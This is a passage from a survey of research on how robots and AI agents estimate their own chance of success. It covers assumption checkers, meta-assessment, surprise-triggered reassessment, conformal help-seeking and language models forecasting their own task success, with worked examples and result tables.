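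They also list limits that would remain however the factors were rearranged. The agent needs a way to predict complete outcomes, which is difficult for a system that has learned what to do without learning a model of its surroundings. The framework assumes that perception is accurate, so it would not detect that a dirty sensor was placing the gang on the wrong street. The people who set the standards also have to know enough about the task to choose sensible ones.

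Their remaining reply is to compare forecasts with outcomes using the Brier score, which requires the forecasts to be probabilities. If someone rescaled the margin-based score of 2/3 into an 83% forecast for the +25 or −5 agent, the expected Brier score would be 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for an accurate forecast of 50%. The share of simulated runs that meet the standard is already a probability, so it is the natural figure to test. Israelsen and colleagues allow the test to use either actual or simulated outcomes, but outcomes simulated in the agent's own model would repeat the model's errors, so the truck would pass the test.

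Real outcomes do reveal a wrong model, but only after losses. While the gang still gives chase and the 90% estimate is right, the expected Brier score is 0.09. Once the ambushes begin, the expected score rises to 0.41. Over twenty deliveries, the dispatcher would see about ten captures, each with its cargo lost, instead of the two the truck had forecast.

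## Checking the assumptions behind a prediction

The dispatcher would eventually learn from the captures that the truck's model was wrong, but signs of a wrong model often appear before the truck loses any cargo. The camera images may be noisier than the software is designed for, or a wheel may pull to one side. A robot that checks its software's assumptions against its sensor readings can catch some of these problems early, in a few cases before it sets off.

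A sound calculation can still give a wrong estimate if the model behind it was wrong from the start, as the truck's was, or if the world has changed since the estimate was made.

### Tracking the designers' assumptions

Every planning or control program works only under certain conditions, and its designers usually know many of them. Cao, Gautam and colleagues developed a method called assumption-alignment tracking and tested it on three robots (*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, 2023). In this method, designers write a small program for each condition, called a checker, that measures how well the condition currently holds.

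One of the three was a simulated robot that had to drive through a maze to its charger within a time limit, guided by an overhead camera. Its mapping software assumed that the images were current and fairly free of noise, and that nothing else in view was the colour of the robot or the charger. The path planner assumed that nothing but the robot moved. The controller assumed that the wheels turned at the expected speed and that the robot drove straight. Some checkers tested these assumptions, and others tested the software's output, for example whether successive maps agreed. Cao and colleagues call both kinds alignment checkers. They also wrote a few progress checkers, which measured things like average speed and the share of the distance covered, to catch problems outside the listed assumptions.

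To turn the checkers' readings into a forecast, the robot starts with the planner's own estimate of the remaining time, which supposes that every assumption holds. It then multiplies this by a correction factor, η:

Predicted total time = time elapsed + η × planner's estimate of remaining time

The factor comes from past runs. For each recorded moment, the designers know the checkers' readings and how long the rest of the run took compared with the planner's estimate. The robot finds the recorded moments with readings closest to its current ones and gives closer matches more weight. Each match supplies a value of η, and so a predicted finishing time. The estimated chance of success is the total weight of the matches whose predicted finishing times fall within the limit.

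Suppose the planner's estimate for a drive is 100 seconds and the limit is 150. The three closest matches have η values of 1.2, 1.3 and 2, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying the estimate by each η gives finishing times of 120, 130 and 200 seconds. The first two are within the limit and their weights add up to 0.8, so the estimated chance of success is 80%.

The robot can make this calculation before it moves, but it needs a first set of sensor readings, so it has to be on site and switched on. A dispatcher could not get an estimate that took account of the roads while the truck was still in the garage.

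| Robot and task | What it observes at the start | Past runs used for prediction | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot driving to its charger | The whole maze | 82, in two mazes | 82, in two other mazes |
| Simulated robot in a grid maze | Its own cell and the adjacent ones | 1,650, with at most one wrong assumption | 1,500, with two wrong assumptions |
| Sawyer robot arm arranging nine blocks | The whole table | 30 | 30 |

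In the driving task, the number of violations per unit of time correlated strongly with completion time (0.78 to 0.89, depending on the maze). Before the robot moved, the estimates were already better than chance at distinguishing runs that would finish within the time limit from runs that would not. Ranking was good early in the run for the driving robot and the Sawyer arm, whose cameras covered the whole scene. The grid robot had to move around to discover that its map was wrong, so its estimates took longer to become useful. By halfway through the allowed time, ranking was good in all three tasks.

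Nearly all the early value came from the alignment checkers, because progress checkers have little to measure at the start. An estimate made before the task therefore depends on which assumptions someone thought to list.

Cao and colleagues also changed conditions partway through some runs. When they made the driving robot's camera noisy after a minute, the estimate from alignment checkers alone fell at once. The estimate from progress checkers alone stayed high for much longer because the first minute had gone well.

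In another run, the researchers damaged a wheel so badly that the robot drove in circles. The checkers detected the violations, but the robot kept predicting success for a long time. The past runs included wheels that pulled to one side, but none that pulled nearly as hard. A nearest-match method always finds the most similar past run, even if it differs greatly from the current run, and here the matches were presumably runs in which a robot with a mild fault still reached the charger.

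The Sawyer arm failed differently. For the first minute, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker that tests whether the world is stationary malfunctioned, and the past runs contained nothing similar, so the alignment checkers gave no warning. The progress checkers gave a warning after 30 to 40 seconds.

The method also takes a lot of work. The driving robot's software took about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment took more than 2,700. Cao and colleagues found that the sensor checkers alone ranked the driving runs well and took much less work, though they don't expect the same subset to be the best choice for other robots. Some assumptions are also hard to check. Cao and colleagues wrote no checker for the Sawyer arm's camera calibration, because a robot can't easily detect bad calibration while it works.

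### A second model that judges the first

The damaged wheel suggests that a robot should also ask how far to believe its own estimate. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, trained a second model to do this. The first model predicts success if its estimate is above 50% and failure otherwise. The second estimates the chance that this prediction is correct. It is a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, and it uses four features:

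- the average distance to the closest matches among past runs
- the first model's certainty in its prediction
- the time or other cost so far, as a share of the predicted total
- the share of the task already completed

The study compared the second model with two standard ways to correct probabilities. Platt scaling uses past outcomes to fit an S-shaped curve that converts raw estimates into probabilities. Isotonic regression does the same with any curve that never falls as the raw estimate rises. Neither can move a lower estimate above a higher one, so the ranking stays almost the same.

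The study measured calibration using expected calibration error. It sorted estimates into ten equal ranges, then averaged the gap between the mean estimate and the observed frequency in each range, weighting each range by its number of estimates.

| Method | Driving: AUROC | Driving: calibration error | Sawyer arm: AUROC | Sawyer arm: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
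| With Platt scaling | 0.911 | 0.7% | Little change | Much lower |
| With isotonic regression | 0.918 | 1.3% | Little change | Much lower |
| First model, more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

Assumption-alignment tracking (first row) ranks well in the driving task and moderately well on the real arm, where its probabilities are off by about 24 percentage points on average. A supervisor who compared those probabilities with a threshold based on the stakes would often decide wrongly.

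The AUROC in the last row is much higher, but it measures how well the second model separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, not successful runs from failed ones, so it can't be fairly compared with 0.774. A supervisor could convert the second model's output into a chance of success. For example, if the first model predicts failure and the second gives that prediction an 80% chance of being correct, the run has a 20% chance of success. An AUROC for this combined estimate could be fairly compared with 0.774, but Cao and colleagues don't report one and leave combining the two models to future work.

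The results also provide little evidence about estimates made before a task, because the study pooled moments from throughout the runs. Two of the four features are zero at the start of every task, so an estimate made then can draw only on the distance to past runs and the first model's certainty. In the driving task, second models with only two features had AUROCs between 0.675 and 0.881, depending on the pair, compared with 0.939 with all four.

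The Sawyer data consist of 13,844 moments, but these appear to come from about 60 runs, so the sample is also smaller than it looks. Cao and colleagues don't state whether moments from the same run could appear in both the training and the test data. If they could, the test would have been easier for both models than a new task.

Distance to past runs is still worth measuring. It should have flagged the damaged wheel, although the study reports no test on a fault missing from the training data. On the Sawyer arm, leaving out distance lowered the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.912, while leaving out the first model's certainty lowered it only to 0.941.

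Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020) described an earlier robot that relied almost entirely on familiarity. It compared the current camera image with images of places it had already seen. If nothing was similar enough, it asked a person whether it was competent there and stored the answer. Their paper, *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, demonstrated this on recorded images from an office building, where the task was to find people. After one round of answers, the robot recognized that it did well in corridors but not in laboratory rooms, where furniture hid people. Although such a robot would notice a strange room, it would overlook a failure in one of its own parts if it was in a familiar corridor.

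### Reassessing when something surprising happens

A robot with a simulator can compare the simulator's predictions with what happens, so it doesn't need a library of past failures. The model-quality factor in FaMSeC is based on this idea, and *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), uses it to decide when an estimate is out of date.

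The comparison uses the surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. If π is the predicted distribution and e is the observation,

SI(e) = ∫ π(x) dx, taken over all x with π(x) < π(e)

The index is near 1 for an observation close to the most likely value and near 0 for one that is almost impossible under the model. Suppose the simulator predicts the robot's distance along its path as a normal distribution with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot is at 8 metres, the index is the probability of being at least 2 metres from the mean in either direction, or about 0.05.

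The algorithm has two stages:

1. Before the task, the robot simulates it several times, computes an outcome assessment and reports it to the supervisor. It stores the predicted states for each moment.
2. During the task, the robot regularly computes the surprise index for each variable that the designers have chosen to monitor, and takes the lowest value. If this is below a threshold δ, the robot runs new simulations from its current state, replaces the stored predictions and reports a new assessment. Otherwise the old assessment stands.

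The robot reassesses when the index falls below the threshold δ, so it never reassesses with δ = 0 and does so at practically every check with δ = 1. Even with a perfect model, the robot sometimes reassesses unnecessarily, because the index for a single variable falls below 0.05 in 5% of checks by chance.

As intended, the index was lower when the robot's model did not match its surroundings. In simulation, the lowest value in each run averaged 0.88 when the model included a patch of rough ground, 0.16 when the model omitted the patch, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the way. In tests with a real wheeled robot, which used sandbags for the rough ground and a cardboard box for the wall, the averages were 0.91, 0.60 and 0.26. Each average comes from 20 runs.

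To find a good threshold, Conlon and his co-authors simulated a drive over rough ground and then up to a wall, neither of which was in the robot's initial model. They tried seven thresholds from 0 to 1. The robot's first assessment gave high confidence that it would arrive within 60 seconds of driving. When the robot recomputed its assessment at every step, this confidence fell after about 20 seconds, as it reached the rough ground, and dropped almost to zero at about 40 seconds, as it found the wall. At low thresholds, the robot rarely updated its first assessment, which was badly wrong by the end.

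Higher thresholds reduced the error (a correlation of −0.75 between threshold and error) but increased the share of time spent on assessment (a correlation of 0.86). A surprise check took 0.003 seconds, while a new assessment took 46 seconds on average, even with only ten simulated runs. That is more than three quarters of the time allowed for driving, though the experiment didn't count assessment time towards the limit. On a real mission, a robot that stopped for every reassessment could miss its deadline. The researchers judged a threshold close to zero to be a good compromise and suggested a higher one for a Mars rover than for a food-delivery robot.

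"Error" here means the squared difference from the assessment recomputed at every step. The experiment therefore measured how closely occasional reassessment matches constant reassessment, not how often either correctly forecast the outcome of a drive.

The 2023 study by Conlon and colleagues comes closer to that because it counted completed deliveries. A simulated agent chose among three destinations on a map with craters and dust, always picking the one with the highest assessment. It made 100 attempts per condition. When the map stayed the same, agents that assessed once did as well as agents that reassessed, and both beat a random choice. When the obstacles moved after ten steps, agents that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than those that assessed once. They could switch destinations as soon as surprising obstacles came into view, before hitting anything. In a separate test,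 confidence also rose when obstacles disappeared, which would help a supervisor who had been holding a robot back unnecessarily.

The 2024 study ended with ten demonstrations on the real robot, using δ = 0.05. Someone placed a box in the robot's path, and it stopped. The simulator had predicted steady movement, so the stop triggered a reassessment, and the robot reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it around the box by remote control and handed control back. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip.

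The algorithm worked as designed, but the supervisor was the study's first author, and anyone watching the robot stop in front of a box would have known it needed help. The paper presents the demonstration as a proof of concept that still needs to be followed by studies with other users.

### What each method needs and what it would miss

The demonstration required the robot both to detect that its model was wrong and to correct it. The robot detected a problem when it unexpectedly stood still, but its confidence fell only because it also recognized the box, with the help of printed markers, and added it to the simulator. Without that correction, the new simulations would have shown a clear path, and the robot could have reported high confidence while standing still.

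| Method | What it needs | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption-alignment tracking | Hand-written checkers; past runs that include failures | Assumptions nobody listed; faults more severe than any in past runs |
| Meta-assessment | A working first model; a second set of past runs | New kinds of failure whose readings resemble those of past successes |
| Event-triggered reassessment | A simulator; sensors that can update it; a choice of variables to monitor | Changes that don't affect the monitored variables; obstacles it can't identify; anything still ahead |

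A check can miss serious problems if it monitors too few variables or tolerates too much error. In the threshold experiment, the robot monitored only its position, and the researchers gave the predictions a minimum spread of about 1 metre to prevent overconfidence. With δ = 0.05, the robot would reassess only once it was about 2 metres from its predicted position, in an area 10 metres long. It would not detect a gripper losing its hold on the cargo.

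For the doughnut truck, a checker could test the assumption that the gang gives chase, but only if a designer had thought to write one. The surprise index could detect a gang that stayed put when the model predicted it would move, provided the truck could see it. Neither method would help with a gang hidden beyond the next junction. Before departure, event-triggered reassessment gives the dispatcher the same estimate as a one-off simulation, because there are no observations yet to compare with the model's predictions.

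### Learned policies that predict their own failure

Many newer robots are controlled by a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. These robots have no separate mapper or planner whose assumptions a designer could list. Researchers have looked for signs of failure in the network itself, but most of their methods work only once the robot is moving.

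*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) is an exception because it mainly studies confidence before the first action. Its models choose each component of a movement from a list of options and assign every option a probability. The baseline confidence is the average probability of the chosen options. These probabilities concern the next movement, and the network never learned to predict whether the whole task would succeed. Zollo and Zemel test whether the probabilities are still related to task success, reasoning that a robot in a familiar situation will tend both to assign higher probabilities to its chosen movements and to succeed.

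They found that the raw confidence was miscalibrated, too high for some components of movement and too low for others, and they propose two remedies. One rewords the instruction several ways ("pick up the coffee cup", "grab the mug") and averages the confidences, which consistently reduced calibration error across models and tasks. The other applies Platt scaling to each component of movement separately. They ran all the tests in simulation, on models already fine-tuned for the tasks. As with the constant forecast of 50%, low calibration error alone doesn't show that the confidence can identify which runs will fail.

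A robot that chains several learned skills can also estimate in advance how likely its plan is to succeed. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a planner predicts the state after each skill, estimates each skill's chance of success from there, and multiplies the chances. Plans chosen this way succeeded nearly as often as those of a planner with access to the true simulation, and the computation was about 10,000 times faster. The predicted success rates were also close to the actual ones on long tasks that were not used to train the skills.

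In tests of video models that simulate a robot's surroundings, predicted success rates have correlated strongly with real ones. These results can help a buyer choose a policy, but they don't show which individual runs will fail. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, each with 90 runs. The video model received the first camera image and the policy's sequence of actions, and GPT-5 judged from the generated video whether the task had succeeded. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) also reports strong correlations when backgrounds changed or distracting objects appeared. When the robots had to handle unfamiliar objects, all the policies did badly and were harder to tell apart.

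Methods that work during a run typically compute a failure score at each step and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold, as in *SAFE* (2025) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025). The detector in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also predicts the type of failure so that the robot can choose a suitable correction. *HELM* (2026) uses the potentially misleading term "pre-execution" for predictions made before each action rather than before the task. It reports an AUROC of 0.847 for predicting failures within the next five steps.

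Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured how early such a warning can come. They ran the model OpenVLA 500 times on ten simulated household tasks, with a 51.6% success rate, and trained simple classifiers on its internal activity to predict failure. On held-out runs, AUROC was 0.68 in the first 80 steps and 0.75 by steps 240 to 319. Part of the early signal may reflect which task the model was given. OpenVLA succeeded 80% of the time at putting a book in a desk caddy but 12% of the time at putting two moka pots on a stove, so a forecast based on the instruction alone would also beat chance.

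They also restarted the simulator from saved states to find each failed run's point of no return, after which the robot almost never recovered. An alarm is useful only before that point. With an alarm threshold of 50%, the classifier caught 88% of failures in time, but it also raised an alarm in 64% of successful runs. Raising the threshold to 90% reduced false alarms to 14% of successful runs, but the classifier then caught 33% of failures in time.

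Robots trained to call for help face the same trade-off. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot policy learned when to consult a second model. When the researchers made the policy continue alone from the point where it first called for help, it succeeded in 78% of trials.

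## Robots that plan around their own limits

FaMSeC passes its ratings to a dispatcher, but a robot that predicts trouble can also respond itself, by taking another route or asking for help. Engineers usually judge such a robot by its performance, but better performance doesn't by itself show that the robot's predictions were accurate.

Caution can help a robot even when its estimate of the risk is poor. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 trips, and obstacles block its usual route on 20 of them. A blocked route delays it by 60 minutes, while a detour that is always clear adds 5. With no warning, the robot loses 1,200 minutes. Now suppose it has a crude alarm that goes off before all 20 blocked trips and 40 of the clear ones, each time giving a 99% chance of a blockage. The true chance after an alarm is only 33%, but by taking a detour each time, the robot loses only 300 minutes in total.

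A robot that has no alarm and always takes the detour loses 500 minutes, so 700 of the 900 minutes saved required no estimate. To show that an estimate helped, an experiment has to compare the robot with an equally cautious one that lacks the estimate, or score the estimates against outcomes.

### Steering around unfamiliar objects

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, tested a simulated lunar rover that steers by camera. Its perception model, a neural network, classifies images by terrain, such as smooth ground or the edge of a crater. The training images contained no astronauts or human-made objects, but the tests put both in the rover's way.

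The rover computes an overall competency score, which estimates the chance that the network has classified the whole image correctly:

Overall score = P(correct, if the image is like the training images) × P(image is like the training images)

The first probability comes from the network's own confidence. The second comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It learned from the same training images, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large rebuilding error lowers the score.

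A regional score does the same for parts of the image. The software divides the image into segments, removes one at a time, and has another network fill the gap. A segment scores low if the filled-in version differs greatly from the original. Together, the scores map the familiar and unfamiliar parts of the view.

Both scores discriminate well as measured by AUROC, which does not measure calibration. The overall score distinguished correctly classified images from images with unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of 0.99, while the best of twelve existing methods reached 0.87. It was worse at catching mistakes on familiar terrain, where its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.93 for an ensemble of networks. The regional score distinguished unfamiliar pixels from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.98, about the same as the best existing method, PaDiM.

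Without competence information, the rover's planner samples 128 possible paths for the next six seconds and picks the one that best approaches the goal. Pohland and Tomlin added two kinds of response to a score below 0.8:

- A turning-based planner makes the rover back up for a second and then turn for a second. If it has regional scores, it checks the area near the rover and turns away from the unfamiliar part.
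- A trajectory-based planner lays each sampled path over the regional map and discards any path that crosses a low-scoring region. It then picks the best remaining path, and backs up and turns only if there is none.

In the five test scenarios, the rover had to drive from one side of an astronaut to the other, from behind an astronaut to the front, up to a habitat, around two sets of ladders, and between the two sets. Each planner had ten trials per scenario.

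| Scores used | Response | Reached goal in time | Collided | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 70% | 70 s |
| Overall | Turning | 10% | 4% | 83 s |
| Regional | Turning | 90% (84%) | 10% (8%) | 66 s (72 s) |
| Regional | Trajectory | 88% (92%) | 8% (16%) | 67 s (67 s) |
| Both | Turning | 88% (76%) | 2% (10%) | 66 s (71 s) |
| Both | Trajectory | 100% (92%) | 4% (14%) | 64 s (65 s) |

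The main figures come from the paper's summary, and those in brackets are averages of its results for the separate scenarios. The two sets should match, but they don't for the four planners with regional scores, and the paper doesn't explain why. In both sets, all four planners reached the goal more often and collided far less than the rover without competence information, but it is less certain which of the four is best.

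"Reached goal" includes trials in which the rover hit something on the way. If success also required avoiding collisions, the rover without competence information would have succeeded in at most 30% of trials.

A rover's performance reveals little about how accurate its competence estimate is. The planner with only the overall score cut collisions from 70% to 4%, but a rover can also avoid collisions by never moving. The planner reached the goal in only 10% of trials, even though its score was excellent at recognizing unfamiliar images. At the habitat, the rover without competence information succeeded in all ten trials with no collisions, while the one with the overall score failed all ten. The habitat was unfamiliar, so the warnings were probably correct, but they kept turning the rover away from its destination.

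How a planner responds to its scores matters just as much. Between the ladders, the turning-based planner with both scores never reached the goal, while the trajectory-based planner with the same scores reached it nine times out of ten.

All the planners use only whether a score is above or below 0.8, so any other score that was above and below 0.8 in the same places would produce the same driving. Pohland and Tomlin didn't run the planners with PaDiM's maps, so it's unclear whether the gains depend on their own estimate or whether any good detector of unfamiliar objects would produce them. They attribute the remaining collisions to errors in the scores and to the rover's narrow field of view, since it has no memory of obstacles it can no longer see.

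### Learning how much supervision to use

The rover decides alone how to respond to a low score. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), a robot decides how much to involve a person in each action by choosing among four levels of autonomy. The table shows the share of actions at each level as a simulated delivery robot repeated the same trip across a campus.

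| Level | The person's part | First run | Run 25 | Run 100 | Run 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Verified | Approves or rejects it beforehand | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | Watches and can override | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | None | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The robot learns how likely the person is to approve, reject or override each action in each situation. Its planner then chooses an action and a level of autonomy together to reach the goal with the lowest total penalty, which includes a penalty for using the person's time. A separate profile lists the levels the robot may use in each situation. The robot must get a person's permission before trying a level outside the profile, a rule that Basich and colleagues call gated exploration.

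On the campus, the robot had to cross roads and go through coloured doors. The meaning of the colours varied from building to building, and the robot could learn it only from feedback. At first, it needed approval or manual help at every obstacle. The share of actions that involved a person rose from 58% in the first run to 88% in run 25. By run 150, the robot no longer asked for approval, but the person still performed one action in eight, the same share as at the start, so the only reduction was in approvals.

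The robot needed about 275 feedback signals to settle on the best level almost everywhere along its route, and about 375 when the start and destination varied. A simulated car that had to pass an obstacle in its lane chose the best level in almost 90% of situations after fewer than 60 signals.

"Best" here means having the lowest penalty given how the person responds, and Basich and colleagues define competence the same way. Competence therefore depends on both the robot and its supervisor, and they acknowledge that the system is only as competent as the supervisor believes it to be. The robot learns to predict approval, which is a good guide to success only if the supervisor is a good judge. A supervisor who approved everything would teach the robot to work unsupervised even where it usually fails.

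The method is better at handling a robot that can't perceive a relevant difference. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but not pull them, and can't tell which doors need pulling. Correct feedback then looks random to the robot, so it ends up acting with less autonomy. All these results come from simulations, and the researchers left experiments with people to future work.

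### Asking for help with a statistical guarantee

A robot can also decide when to ask without any history of working with its supervisor. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's probabilities into a set of options that will contain the correct one at a chosen rate. In their system, KnowNo, a language model plans the robot's next step:

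1. The researchers collect N example scenarios. In each, the language model lists four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and a person marks the correct one. The example's score is 1 minus the probability of the correct option.
2. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the failure rate they will tolerate. Call this score q.
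3. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

With 400 examples and a tolerated failure rate of 15%, q is the 341st score. Suppose that score is 0.8. The robot then keeps options with a probability of at least 20%. Someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal one 35%, the robot asks which to use. If the model gives the plastic bowl 90%, the robot uses it without asking.

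The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st score is therefore at least 341/401, or 85%. When it is no higher, the correct option is in the set, and either the robot carries it out or the person picks it. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

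For tasks with several steps, the score uses the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. Ren and colleagues also calibrate slightly more strictly than in the example, so that they can reuse one set of calibration examples for all later tasks and the guarantee still holds with 99% confidence.

The guarantee assumes that new scenarios resemble the examples, the person answers correctly, the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and the robot can carry out any plan it selects. It also holds only on average, so a robot that succeeds 85% of the time overall might do much worse on vague instructions.

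| Test on a real robot | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food on a table, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food on a table, never asks | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen tasks, simpler rule | None | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen tasks, never asks | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |

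In the kitchen, the robot met its 85% target for correct plans but completed only 76% of tasks, because it failed to carry out some of those plans. Anyone who took 85% as the chance of finishing a task would have overestimated it by 9 percentage points.

When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters regardless of content, 87% of plans were still correct. The robot made up for the worse probabilities by asking for help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%. A model that assigned probabilities at random could also meet the target by asking for help almost every time.

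The success rate is therefore almost useless for judging the quality of the estimate. The number of requests for help needed to reach a given success rate is a better measure, but it also depends on how the robot uses the estimate. For example, the simpler rule in the table, which adds options until their total probability passes a threshold, used the same model's probabilities as KnowNo but needed 14 percentage points more help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner to change the probabilities themselves, so that conformal prediction leads to fewer requests.

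The assumption about similar scenarios is the most likely to fail when the world changes. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses conformal prediction to translate instructions into formal task descriptions. It still performed reasonably well on kinds of task missing from its examples, but the guarantee no longer held. A doughnut truck that had calibrated its requests while the gang was chasing it would lose its guarantee once the ambushes began.

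### Recognizing a task the robot can't do

KnowNo mostly addresses uncertainty about what the person wants. It assumes the robot can do it, which is often false for learned policies. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) points out that vision-language-action models output an action for every input, even when the instruction is empty or names something the robot can't act on. These models never learn to hold still because their training pairs every input with a demonstrated action.

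*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extended conformal prediction to cases where a robot can't do the task. The robot's policy proposes several sequences of actions, and a learned world model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words and compares them with the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If the conformal set contains one sequence, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to correct its movements and learns from the corrections.

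In ambiguous scenarios, this improved performance by 30% over methods that don't calibrate the vision-language model. The approach comes closer than KnowNo to estimating competence in advance, because the robot considers what its actions would achieve before it moves. But errors in the world model affect the robot's choice, as they do in FaMSeC's simulations.

A robot can also monitor its policy's probabilities for signs of trouble as it works. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) compared a conformal threshold on the policy's uncertainty with a small trained classifier that tracks how the uncertainty changes within each step. In failed runs, the classifier called for help at 47% of steps and the conformal rule at 12%. In successful runs, where help was unnecessary, the rates were 5% and 3%. An expert had to label every step of the classifier's training runs. A version trained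 only on whether each run succeeded called for help at about 11% of steps in failed runs.

### Predicting the supervisor

KnowNo's guarantee depends on help always being available and correct, and it doesn't account for the burden on the person helping. Some robots also model the person. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. For each object, the robot could try alone or ask the person to do it by remote control, and the person could interrupt an attempt. The human-robot team scored 3 points for a successful attempt, lost 4 for a failure, gained 1 when the robot asked for help, and got nothing if the person interrupted.

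Mangalindan and colleagues fixed the robot's success rate at 97% for easy objects and 75% for hard ones. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object was therefore worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, slightly more than the 1 point for asking. But people sometimes interrupted the robot. The researchers estimated from the behaviour of 33 participants that people let it try a hard object 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low. Accounting for interruptions, an attempt was worth about 1.18 points with high trust and 0.54 with low trust.

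Under the resulting policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects. With hard ones, it asks unless the estimated probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. The arithmetic above gives the same threshold, since at that probability people let the robot try 80% of the time and an attempt is worth 1 point. The researchers also accounted for each action's effect on later trust, but this seems to have made almost no difference. They suggest that asking for help can repair trust, but the estimated chance of repair was 13% per request, with an uncertainty of 17 percentage points.

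In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust and never asked. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other. Average trust, measured by a questionnaire, was also higher with the trust-aware robot (50.7 versus 44.9). Both robots had the same abilities and the same correct estimate of them, so the improvement came from predicting what the supervisor would do.

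In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) gave the human supervisor a second task, tracking a target, and had the robot model the supervisor's engagement as well as trust. The robot's policy outperformed a baseline for most participants.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, also took into account that help doesn't always work. Their exploration robot learned from 134 simulated runs to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much it would make if a person intervened. The researchers compared it with a robot that sends an alert whenever it has barely moved for 12 seconds or has explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The robot with the learned policy explored more efficiently, made more progress per alert and required less work from the operator. The policy also helped novices without hindering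 experts.

Comparing the robot with one that follows a fixed rule is a harder test than comparing it with one that never asks for help, because the fixed rule is already a crude warning signal. But the robot's estimate of its own progress can't explain all of the improvement, since the policy also learned when a person's help tends to be useful.

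## Asking language models to predict their own success

The simplest way to estimate whether an agent will complete a task is to ask the model beforehand. An engineering manager can do this before giving a bug to a coding agent, with no simulator in which to rehearse the fix. To test such estimates, researchers show the model a task, ask for its probability of success, let the agent attempt the task in a separate session, and score the forecast against the outcome.

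The prompt can be very short. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave each model the text of a task and asked for a single number between 0 and 1. It is harder to make sure that the model gives the number before it starts work. A model can solve a short problem in its hidden reasoning, and the number is then its confidence in a finished answer. Researchers avoid this by switching off the reasoning, telling the model not to start on a solution, or choosing tasks that take many steps on a computer.

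The method grew out of research on question answering. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues distinguished the probability that a model's answer is correct from the probability, estimated before it answers, that it knows the answer. They called the second P(IK), for "I know". In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues count the learned predictor of P(IK) as a direct precedent for assessing a problem before attempting it.

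### Short coding tasks and long ones

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested Llama, GPT and Claude models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They told each model not to solve the task, warned it that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake, and asked it for its chance of success as a percentage. Models that can reason at length had to answer without doing so.

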